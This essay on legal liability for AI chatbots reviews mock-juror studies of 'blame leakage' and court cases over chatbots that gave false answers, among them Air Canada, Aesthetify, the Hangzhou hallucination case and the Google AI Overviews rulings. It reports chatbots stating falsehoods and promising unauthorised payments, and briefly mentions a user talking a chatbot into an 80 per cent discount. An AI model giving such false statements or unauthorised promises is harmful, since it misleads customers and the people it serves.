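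Of the 190 participants who passed the attention check on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted it much more often in the manuscript and data stories (40 and 37 per cent of verdicts) than in the kidnapping and diet stories (16 and 10 per cent). This makes sense, because nothing in the kidnapping and diet stories showed that the AI had contributed to the harm. The blame in the diet story is stranger, since the AI's plan was safe and came with the right warning.

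One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data and assigned the company no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is the *autonomy defence*, the argument that the defendant is not responsible because the AI acted on its own. Another juror gave the AI 35 per cent but added that it could delete the files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

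*Blame leakage* is the shift of blame from an AI to its user or victim once the AI itself can't be at fault. Measuring it requires a view of where the blame should have gone. *Absolute* leakage assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, much as an employer usually has to pay for an employee's carelessness. If a is the AI's share in Phase 1, and Δ is the change in a party's share between Phase 1 and Phase 2, then

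L_abs = Δ_victim + Δ_user = a − Δ_deployer

*Proportional* leakage assumes only that the three remaining parties should keep the same shares relative to one another. A party with a share s in Phase 1 should then have

s̃ = 100 × s / (100 − a)

in Phase 2. Let E be a party's actual share in Phase 2 minus s̃. The leakage is

L_prop = E_victim + E_user = −E_deployer

Three jurors (P167, P099 and P033) divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way in Phase 1. They gave the novelist 10 per cent, the deployer 40, the editor 35 and the AI 15. On the absolute standard, the deployer's share should therefore rise by the AI's 15 per cent, to 55 per cent. On the proportional standard, each remaining share grows by a factor of 100/85, to about 11.8 per cent for the novelist, 47.1 for the deployer and 41.2 for the editor.

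| Juror | Novelist | Deployer | Editor | L_abs | L_prop | Novelist recovers if both can pay | Novelist recovers if only the deployer can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The dollar amounts assume that each defendant pays only its own share. P167 gave the AI's 15 points to the deployer, so there was no leakage. P099 wrote that the people and the company involved should share the responsibility, and scaled up everyone's share. This gives 8 points of absolute leakage, 2 to the novelist and 6 to the editor, but almost no proportional leakage. P033 reassigned the AI's 15 points and also took 10 from the deployer, giving all 25 to the novelist and the editor. If the editor had no money, the novelist could end up $25,000 worse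 off than under P167's verdict.

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 verdicts that passed the check. Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of these (73 per cent), with blame going to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. They found proportional leakage in 26 of the 95 verdicts for which they could calculate it (27 per cent). They could not calculate it for the other two because participants had given the AI all the fault. They ignored differences of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger.

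The 27 per cent figure is more informative than the 73 per cent, which includes jurors like P099 who merely rescaled their shares. The absolute standard behind the 73 per cent is also hard to defend in stories where the deployer contributed nothing to the harm. The published percentages imply that these stories, the kidnapping and the diet, produced 25 of the 97 verdicts. Even if blame leaked in all 25, it must also have leaked in at least 46 of the other 72, so the stories with innocent deployers can't account for most of the absolute leakage.

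Some of the proportional leakage could come from people who would have changed their minds anyway. Nguyen and colleagues can't tell how many, because they had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. Not everyone shifted blame to the user or victim. One juror wrote in Phase 2 that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

Seeing a mind in AI explained little of the blame. At the end of the study, participants rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far they can feel pain and pleasure. The correlations with the fault they had given the AI were 0.12 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and neither was clearly different from zero. Joo had found correlations of 0.36 and 0.39, but had asked about the AI in the story. Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI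 in daily life, and two-thirds of their participants gave it the lowest possible rating for feeling. The two results are compatible. Someone can apply a legal test of carelessness to a machine, as several of these jurors did, without thinking that it feels anything.

### From mock jurors to real juries

In Phase 3, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether knowing the financial consequences changes a verdict. Under the American rule of *contributory negligence*, a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing, while a milder American rule bars recovery once the victim's share of fault reaches 50 per cent. Jurors who felt sorry for a victim could get around such a rule by assigning the victim less fault.

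Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned a rule with a fault threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only rules without thresholds. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve the compensation, and otherwise repeated the same explanation. No single rule had a significant effect, but together the rules made verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more common. So a victim whose share of fault has grown through leakage can't count on the jury to notice the loss of compensation and correct it.

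Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI, which would let the victim collect the whole award from either. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money but, as the researchers acknowledge, not when it shifts to the victim.

Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another before they agree on a verdict, whereas these participants read a paragraph and decided alone. Discussion might reduce the leakage of blame away from the company if one juror pointed out that the company should answer for its own product, or increase it if the jury included someone as impressed by the AI's independence as the juror who let the company off. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

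The researchers also invented the scenarios and told participants what the facts were, for example that the company could easily have made the AI ask before deleting files. In the real dispute over the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, the charity and its vendor disagreed about who had known about the upgrade, and a jury would have had to settle that before dividing fault. A trial would also last longer and have higher stakes than an online survey.

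The samples are narrow too. Carro and Lagnado recruited English speakers in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nguyen and colleagues used the same site and accepted only Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. Of the 312 people who opened their survey, 94 gave up. Those who remained were probably better than most jurors at careful reading and arithmetic, but not necessarily fairer.

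### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, and so protects the rest of the system. The phrase refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The safety driver in Uber's fatal test crash is a standard example. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also discusses the pilots of Air France flight 447. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. If a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that could harm the patient, people may blame the nurse whose job is to check its advice.

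Carro and Lagnado's results count somewhat against the crumple-zone idea. In Study 4, the developer said that users should supervise the AI continuously, but the user, Brown, went shopping instead. Users typically become crumple zones in this way, yet participants rated Brown's blame at 36.4 and the developer's at 82.2. However, they knew that the developer had skimped on testing. Brown was also an ordinary customer, unlike the nurse and the Uber driver, whose job was to supervise.

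*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) supports Elish more directly. After a bad moral outcome, people held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. This fits the role swap in Study 3, where people blamed the AI less than Brown for the same decision. An AI colleague takes less of the blame than a human colleague can, and may leave more for the person working with it. Research on cars is divided. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people in one experiment blamed the automated driver less than the human driver when both had made mistakes, while people in another blamed automated drivers more.

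Blame leakage resembles Elish's crumple zone, but the blame reaches more parties. The user's share grew in 48 of the 71 verdicts with absolute leakage, as Elish would expect, but the victim's share also grew in 40. The novelist whose manuscript leaked, for example, had not operated anything or supervised anyone. A victim can take on blame simply because they are still on the list of parties to blame when the AI is removed.

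People in the crumple zone may not feel as responsible as others think they are. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, but an AI system limited some participants to four, two or one. Those with a single option felt less responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. This might be how a responsibility gap looks to the person involved.

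A nurse in this position could reasonably feel that she had no real choice, while the patient's family holds her responsible for approving the medicine. For her check to be meaningful, the hospital has to give her enough time and information to judge the chatbot's advice, and the authority to reject it.

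## Court rulings against companies that deploy chatbots

The mock jurors could assign some of the fault to an AI until the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person. Judges start from that rule, but they have reached different decisions on similar complaints. A Canadian tribunal in 2024 and a German court in 2026 ruled against companies whose website chatbots had given false answers. In 2025 a Chinese court dismissed a claim against a company whose chatbot had promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong.

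### What Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot's reply, quoted in part in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), stated that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

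The reply also linked to the airline's "Bereavement travel" page, where the airline stated the opposite rule, that it did not accept requests for the reduced fare after a trip. Opening the link would have exposed the mistake, but the reply gave no sign of one.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the bereavement fare at about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the trip. Moffatt booked the outward flight for C$794.98 and, five days later, the return flight for C$845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, the day before flying home.

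Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat, and a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

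### How the tribunal reached its decision

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation". Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, supplied the term and then went through each element of the claim.

The duty of care was easy to establish because Moffatt was buying a service from Air Canada. There was also little doubt that the chatbot's statement was misleading, since the airline had already admitted it.

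Carelessness was harder to establish. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, because the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot or why customers should check one part of its website against another. These are good reasons to think Moffatt was entitled to believe the chatbot, but they provide almost no evidence of how carefully the airline had set it up. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, makes the same criticism and suggests that Air Canada could have defended itself by describing how it trained and tested the chatbot.

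The finding was probably still right. An airline can predict that customers will ask its chatbot about bereavement fares. An employee could have asked the chatbot about them and compared its answer with the policy page in a few minutes, so the burden of the precaution, B in the negligence formula, was tiny.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and pursued the refund for months afterwards, which supported this.

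To calculate the loss, Rivers subtracted what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate from what Moffatt had paid:

damages = price paid − (bereavement fare + charges + tax)

Moffatt had claimed $880, treating $380 as the full cost of each flight. Rivers added airport charges and tax to the $380 and set damages at $650.88. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

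The damages should have been $670.88, but Rivers made two $10 errors in the airline's favour. He gave the total for the two tickets as $1,630.36, although his own figures add up to $1,640.36, and he overstated the bereavement fare for the outward flight by $10.

Rivers awarded Moffatt roughly what the chatbot had offered, but as compensation for a false statement, not to enforce a binding promise. He took $380 as the fare's market value. He could have justified the figure more simply by reasoning that Moffatt could have asked for the discount before flying if the chatbot had given the correct rule.

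### The "separate legal entity" argument

The case is best known for the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity, which Air Canada may never have made. Rivers recorded the airline as arguing that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and noted that it did not explain why. He then wrote, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The words "in effect" introduce his own account of what the argument implied, not a quotation from the airline.

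Later accounts often overlook this distinction. Sookman writes that Air Canada asserted that the chatbot was a separate entity, and Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, also attributes the argument to the airline. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), a Canadian litigation firm's commentary, more carefully describes it as Rivers's interpretation of the airline's position.

The argument that Rivers recorded is also odd because employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers, so grouping the chatbot with the staff should have weakened the airline's case. The argument's wording resembles the exclusion clauses in transport contracts, and Air Canada also said that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, protected it. The airline may have been making a contractual argument badly. Rivers could not tell, because it had not given him the relevant part of the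 tariff.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among law professors (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), Barry Allan wondered whether the airline had borrowed from defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. But a regional court in Munich has since treated Google's AI-generated overviews as the company's own content (LG München I, 2026).

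Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada had not told him. There was no evidence about who had built it, so he did not discuss the developer, and the case does not show how to divide blame between developer and deployer.

According to *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?*, Air Canada could have named a chatbot supplier as a third party and asked it to contribute. The supplier would presumably have replied that the airline had trained the chatbot badly. Moffatt might then have wanted to sue the supplier too, but Ontario's courts, for example, had not yet decided whether such a company owes a duty of care to its customers' customers.

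The chatbot may not have used AI. In an update, Sookman cites an article from the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, which reported that the airline had not developed it with AI. If so, the decision mostly applies older law to a newer kind of web page. Sookman cites a 1972 American case in which an insurer had to honour a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

The decision also carries very little weight as precedent. The tribunal is comparable to a small claims court, and no other court has to follow it. Rivers decided the case from documents, without an oral hearing. An employee represented Air Canada, and Paul Daly pointed out in the exchange that the tribunal generally doesn't allow lawyers to represent parties. Steve Hedley, who started the exchange, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, but Kelvin Low thought that Rivers' central point "must be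 correct". A higher court would probably agree that a company can't escape responsibility for its website by automating the answers, but it would want better evidence of carelessness.

### The German doctors who were not specialists

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in a case involving Aesthetify, a company that offers minor cosmetic procedures. Aesthetify had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. The company's managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

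On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. The rest of the website had never claimed that they were specialists.

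A consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off, then had it changed. A new instruction required the model to respond neutrally to questions containing *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter removed the word from its replies. Aesthetify admitted that the answers had been false but would not sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the chatbot repeated them, so the association sued.

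Aesthetify argued much more clearly than Air Canada that the chatbot had acted on its own. It said the system produced answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, without any human decision. California had already barred this autonomy defence by statute in 2025. Aesthetify added that an outside contractor had built, configured and trained the chatbot, using only the company's own website texts, which were accurate. It also said nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had produced the answer.

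None of this helped Aesthetify. The judges held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct under German unfair competition law, because a company's conduct includes what it does by technical means. They relied on an earlier Federal Court of Justice ruling that a company was responsible for contracts its software generated from customers' inputs, even though in that case, too, no employee had decided the wording of each one. The statute also made Aesthetify answerable for the contractor's work.

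The judges treated the repair as proof that Aesthetify could control the chatbot. American courts generally refuse to accept later repairs as evidence of carelessness, but they can accept them as evidence of control when a defendant disputes having it, as Aesthetify did.

Aesthetify also argued that it could not have foreseen the mistake. The judges thought foreseeability was irrelevant because the case concerned the company's own conduct, not a third party's. They added that the argument would have failed anyway, because people considering cosmetic procedures will obviously ask whether the doctors are specialists, and the company itself advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff. The company could have installed the filter as easily before launch as afterwards.

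The judges did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with leading questions. The questions about Rick and Nick were neutral, so this case differed from the attack on Tay.

The ruling forbids Aesthetify from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The company must also pay the association €260 for the warning letter. DLA Piper describes the doctors as liable, but the order is against their company. No patient had to show that the chatbot persuaded her to book a treatment.

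The court usually hears appeals, but it heard this case at first instance and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The ruling was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper wrote that month that the case "remains on appeal", which may mean only that the court had allowed an appeal, not that one had been filed.

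### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, heard a case against a company that was both developer and deployer, because it ran a general-purpose chat app on its own language model. On 29 June 2025, a man named Liang used the app to ask about applying to a university (Song and Wu, 2026, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for China's court newspaper). He was asking on behalf of a sibling (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*).

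The chatbot gave Liang false information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, it still said that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if its answer was wrong. After he showed it the admissions information from the university's website, it acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there but asked for only 9,999 yuan.

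The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Neither side appealed. The court had not published the full judgment by February 2026, so the available accounts rely heavily on the court's summary.

Liang argued that the company had to honour the promise and that it had wronged him by giving him false information.

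The promise was not binding because Chinese law requires a declaration of intent. The judges held that an AI is not a legal person, so it could not make such a declaration itself or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to convey its own intention, and it had never said it would stand by whatever the model generated. The judges also thought that ordinary business practice gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer of compensation.

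On the false information, the judges first decided that the app was a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. They reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which to inspect its quality, that its output is not usually highly dangerous, and that the company has limited control over individual answers. They also feared that strict liability would hold back the AI industry. This last reason is more about policy than Liang's case, and it would apply equally to many industries that do face strict liability.

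The judges then said that a careful company must keep prohibited content out of its chatbot's answers and use the accuracy measures that are normal in its industry. It must also warn users prominently that the answers can be wrong, with specific warnings where serious interests are at stake. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the ruling for Song and Wu, explains that the duty about prohibited content requires a result, so failing to keep it out is itself a fault. The duty about accuracy requires only reasonable effort.

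The judges found that the company had done enough by putting warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and by using retrieval, which adds passages from documents to the model's input.

Liang also had no evidence of harm. He said that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and that he had spent time and money checking it, but the judges found that it had not affected the decision about where to apply. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* summarises the ruling as requiring users to show both fault and harm.

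### Why the results differ

Rivers and the judges in Hamm and Hangzhou all refused to treat the chatbot as responsible for its own words, but they differed on whether those words counted as the company's. In Canada and Germany they did, because the chatbot was only a tool. The Hangzhou court gave the chatbot's not being a person as a reason why its promise bound nobody.

| | Air Canada | Aesthetify | Hangzhou |
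|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Compensation for a careless false statement | An order to stop misleading advertising | Payment of a promise, and compensation for false information |
| Subject of the false answer | The airline's refund rules | The company's doctors | An unrelated university |
| Reliance | Moffatt bought two tickets | Enough that the answers could mislead an average consumer | Liang disputed the answer in the same chat |
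| Loss | Proved | Not required | Not proved |
| Warnings about errors | Decision mentions none | Company argued that people know AI makes mistakes | In three places |
| Result | Company pays | Company must stop | Claim dismissed |

Much of the difference comes from what the claimants asked for. A promise binds a company because the company meant to commit itself, or gave that impression. A false statement can mislead a customer even if no one intended it to, so Rivers and the German judges did not have to look for an intention behind the chatbot's output. Liang had to address intention because part of his case was that the company owed him what the chatbot had promised.

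Hinojosa thinks courts should enforce chatbots' promises through *apparent authority*. Under this doctrine, a business must honour a deal it never authorised if its own conduct led a customer to reasonably believe that its agent could make the deal. The doctrine would suit many customer service chatbots, because a business that puts a chatbot on its website under its own brand invites people to trust it. It would not have helped Liang, because the Hangzhou judges ruled out both agency and reasonable reliance.

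Hinojosa's own example is weak support for customers' claims. A man reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to raise his discount to 80 per cent, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the man's deposit. Someone who has to work that hard for a discount has good reason to suspect that the company never approved it.

The subject of the false answer matters even more. Air Canada knew its refund rules and Aesthetify knew its doctors' qualifications, so each could have tested its chatbot on an obvious question and recognised a wrong answer. The Hangzhou company's users could ask about anything, and according to CTILS, the judges thought the company lacked the technical ability to check every answer for accuracy. The company could still have stopped its chatbot from promising users the company's money, a much narrower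 task, but the published accounts don't make clear whether the judges considered this.

Moffatt and Liang also differ in reliance and loss. Moffatt spent more than $1,600 after reading the chatbot's answer. Liang had already challenged the answer and suspected that the chatbot was unreliable when he received the promise. Other users may be less sceptical. Sixth Tone mentions an AI that offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and gave a date for signing the contract.

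The sharpest disagreement is about whether users should have to check a chatbot's answers. Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges in Hamm replied that no such general scepticism exists, and that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. Rivers saw no reason why airline customers should have to double-check. But Xiao, a judge who heads a division of the Hangzhou court, wrote alongside Song and Wu's report that the public should verify what chatbots say and not treat them as reliable authorities.

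Both positions make sense for the chatbots concerned. A company whose chatbot answers questions on any subject can't verify every answer, so a warning gives users useful information. An airline could check its chatbot's information about its own fares once for everybody, but if it warns customers not to trust the chatbot, it is asking each of them to do that check instead.

DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may show courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. That fits the Aesthetify case fairly well, because the order against the company did not depend on carelessness. It fits the Air Canada case less well, because Rivers required carelessness, though he accepted thin evidence of it. An airline that could show thorough testing might have won.

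### Air Canada under the Hangzhou reasoning

If the chatbot in Moffatt's case had been a language model, and Moffatt had argued in the Hangzhou court that its 90-day offer bound the airline, the court would have started with the rule that an AI cannot declare intent or act as an agent. Applied strictly, that rule would defeat the claim.

The court's other reasons would have been weaker against Air Canada. The airline used its chatbot to tell customers about its own terms, which comes much closer to conveying the company's intentions than a chat app's comments on a university do. Customers also normally rely on an airline's support service about refunds. The offer described an ordinary procedure, with a form and a deadline, and did not look like a bet. If the chatbot was an older system that returned prewritten text, the promise would be even stronger, because an employee or contractor would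 have written those words for customers to read.

Moffatt would have had a better chance with a claim over the false information. The court would have required proof of fault, and the airline's silence about its chatbot might have hurt it less than it did in Canada. But Moffatt had the screenshot, the contradictory policy page and the representative's admission that the words were misleading. The Hangzhou company showed that it had warnings and technical safeguards, while the Canadian decision mentions neither for Air Canada, and the link to the policy page did not warn that the chatbot might be wrong.

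The court would also have had less reason to be lenient about the accuracy of an airline's chatbot. It excused the Hangzhou company partly because people can ask a general-purpose chatbot about anything, whereas an airline's chatbot handles a limited set of questions that the airline can already answer. Checking the chatbot's answers against the airline's own policy pages would be a modest precaution.

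Moffatt could easily have proved loss and causation, since he had receipts, had asked about the discount before booking and had applied within the deadline. He would probably also have won under the Hangzhou reasoning. Liang would almost certainly have lost before Rivers too, because he had no loss to claim.

If the chatbot had prominently warned customers to confirm fare rules on the policy page before booking, the Hangzhou court might well have found that Air Canada had been careful enough. Rivers would have had to reconsider whether Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable, but his remarks about double-checking suggest that he would have been reluctant to decide the case on the warning alone.

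Chinese consumers' disputes often resemble Moffatt's more than Liang's. Legal Daily's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026) reports that the China Consumers Association saw more complaints about AI in the first half of 2026. In some, a customer had bought something because a customer service chatbot made a clear promise about prices, discounts or after-sales terms, and the business then refused to honour the promise, saying that an AI's answers do not represent the company. Zhong's *我国首个AI客服协同国标9月1日实施* (2026) describes a delivery rider who appealed against a fine. The chatbot promised him a refund, but a human agent later said its replies were "for reference only".

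A voluntary national standard on how chatbots and human staff should share customer service took effect in China on 1 September 2026. Regulators can't punish a company merely for ignoring it. Wu Yansong, who helped draft it, told Legal Daily that courts could use it as a guide to normal industry practice. According to Zhong, Wu also says that businesses must answer for their service chatbots' replies and can't refuse to keep a promise because an AI made it. That is a drafter's opinion and does not bind any court, but a Chinese customer in Moffatt's position could cite it against the Hangzhou ruling.

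## Court rulings against companies that develop models

The Hangzhou court was lenient towards a company whose users could ask its chatbot about anything. In May 2026, a court in Munich was much stricter with Google, whose AI Overviews, shown above its search results, also answer questions about anything. Google develops its own models, so it had no supplier to blame and argued instead that the overviews merely passed on what other websites contained.

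### Why Munich treated AI Overviews as Google's own words

A Munich publisher with twelve brands, together with one of its subsidiaries, applied for an injunction against Google. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, the suggested search produced an AI overview that began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a similar text. Between them, the overviews described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place, and links to companies the publisher had nothing to do with. Both cited as their first source a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

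Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that under German law, the operator of a search engine that only points to other people's pages contributes only indirectly to any harm, and has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. Anyone who makes a statement is directly liable for it. The Munich I Regional Court (LG München I) put Google in this stricter category.

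One was that the overviews used their own words and a structure that none of the linked pages had. They answered the search with a "yes", sorted the supposed tricks under headings and ended with advice for victims.

The judges gave most weight to claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection to the other companies. Nobody else had made these claims, so Google could hardly have been passing them on.

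The judges also saw a gap in the law's protection. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites over claims they had never made, so if Google had to remove only obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue. Matthias concluded from his responsibility gap that sometimes nobody is responsible, but the Munich judges treated the gap they saw as a reason to hold Google liable. This reasoning is easier to justify for an order to stop than for moral blame.

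Google relied on two rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court decided that a search engine need not check pages in advance, because people could not use the internet without search and the operator has no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges replied that people can manage without AI summaries, since the links already make the internet usable, and that Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The other ruling, from 2013, limited Google's duties over autocomplete suggestions. The Munich judges thought an AI overview went well beyond autocomplete because it gives an answer rather than just suggesting a question.

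The judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained. The publisher's lawyers sent Google a letter and an email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

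At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that people are liable for a false statement even if others could have checked it. German press law already applies the same principle to protect people from misleading front pages, because many readers never turn to the article inside. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

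Users who follow the links may often fail to confirm even correct answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that 91 per cent of the overviews' answers were correct but that the linked sources did not support 56 per cent of those correct answers. Google nevertheless repeated after the ruling that "people can dig deeper and verify".

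The injunction did not require Google to be at fault, and it awards no damages. It forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to PPC Land, Google also had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, and customers' complaints on review sites did not prove it. The publisher lost on two points. It could not disprove a claim that it worked with a debt collection agency, which the judges thought too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google, and neither overview contained another statement it objected to.

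The ruling was not final in June 2026. Google told Xpert.Digital that it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

### The Berlin ruling on imitation perfumes

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected an application by a member of a perfume and cosmetics group that sells through selected dealers. The applicant relied on trademark and competition law to object to AI-generated content in a search engine about imitations of its scents.

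According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges refused to treat Google's AI Overviews as Google's own commercial communication. They reasoned that users understand the overviews as summaries of other websites and that Google only provides the technical framework. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* quotes them calling the overviews a "new search result format".

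The publisher objected to false accusations that no website had made. The perfume company's case depended on whether Google was using the company's brands in Google's own commercial communication, and even an accurate summary of websites that compare perfumes could raise that complaint. A higher court could therefore agree with both results, holding Google liable for false claims that its model adds without treating every summary as Google's advertising.

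It would have more trouble agreeing with both sets of reasons, because the judges disagreed about what an ordinary user takes an overview to be. The Munich judges' point about invented claims is the strongest, since it holds whichever view is right. Even if users assume that an invented connection came from another website, it is not that website's statement. Their point about wording is weaker, because every summary uses its own words, so Google could be held liable for an accurate summary of somebody else's false article. Grünecker raises a similar objection, noting that search engines have long ranked and processed information automatically.

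Vetrugno sees German courts converging on direct responsibility, citing the Hamm ruling on the cosmetic doctors and two 2025 rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. PPC Land reports that the Frankfurt court accepted the principle of direct responsibility but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. It is too early to say the courts are converging, because the Berlin ruling does not fit this pattern.

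### How OpenAI defeated Mark Walters

Fault matters much more in American defamation law. A private person usually has to show that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed. ChatGPT generated a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him, as the ABA Journal reports.

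In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman gives three separate grounds for the decision. First, the text had no defamatory meaning for Riehl, who had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT invented things and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and the judge found no basis for any other kind.

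Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader who sat on the foundation's board, and the lawsuit was more recent than the training data for his version of ChatGPT. A stranger checking Walters's background before hiring him might have believed ChatGPT's whole output. Goldman points out that if general warnings are always enough to defeat a claim, nobody can win a case of this kind. Cason's decision does not go that far, because she judged what a reader in Riehl's position would have concluded.

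Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would make things up. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake no matter how hard it tried to prevent it. That is a good answer to Walters, but it doesn't rule out a claim by a plaintiff who can name a specific precaution that OpenAI skipped. Walters did not say what a careful company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts against invented answers "industry-leading". Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard.

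Cason ruled against Walters because he offered no evidence of carelessness. Air Canada, as the defendant, had lost because it offered no evidence that it had taken care. Cason's approach is more orthodox, since the burden of proof is normally on the plaintiff.

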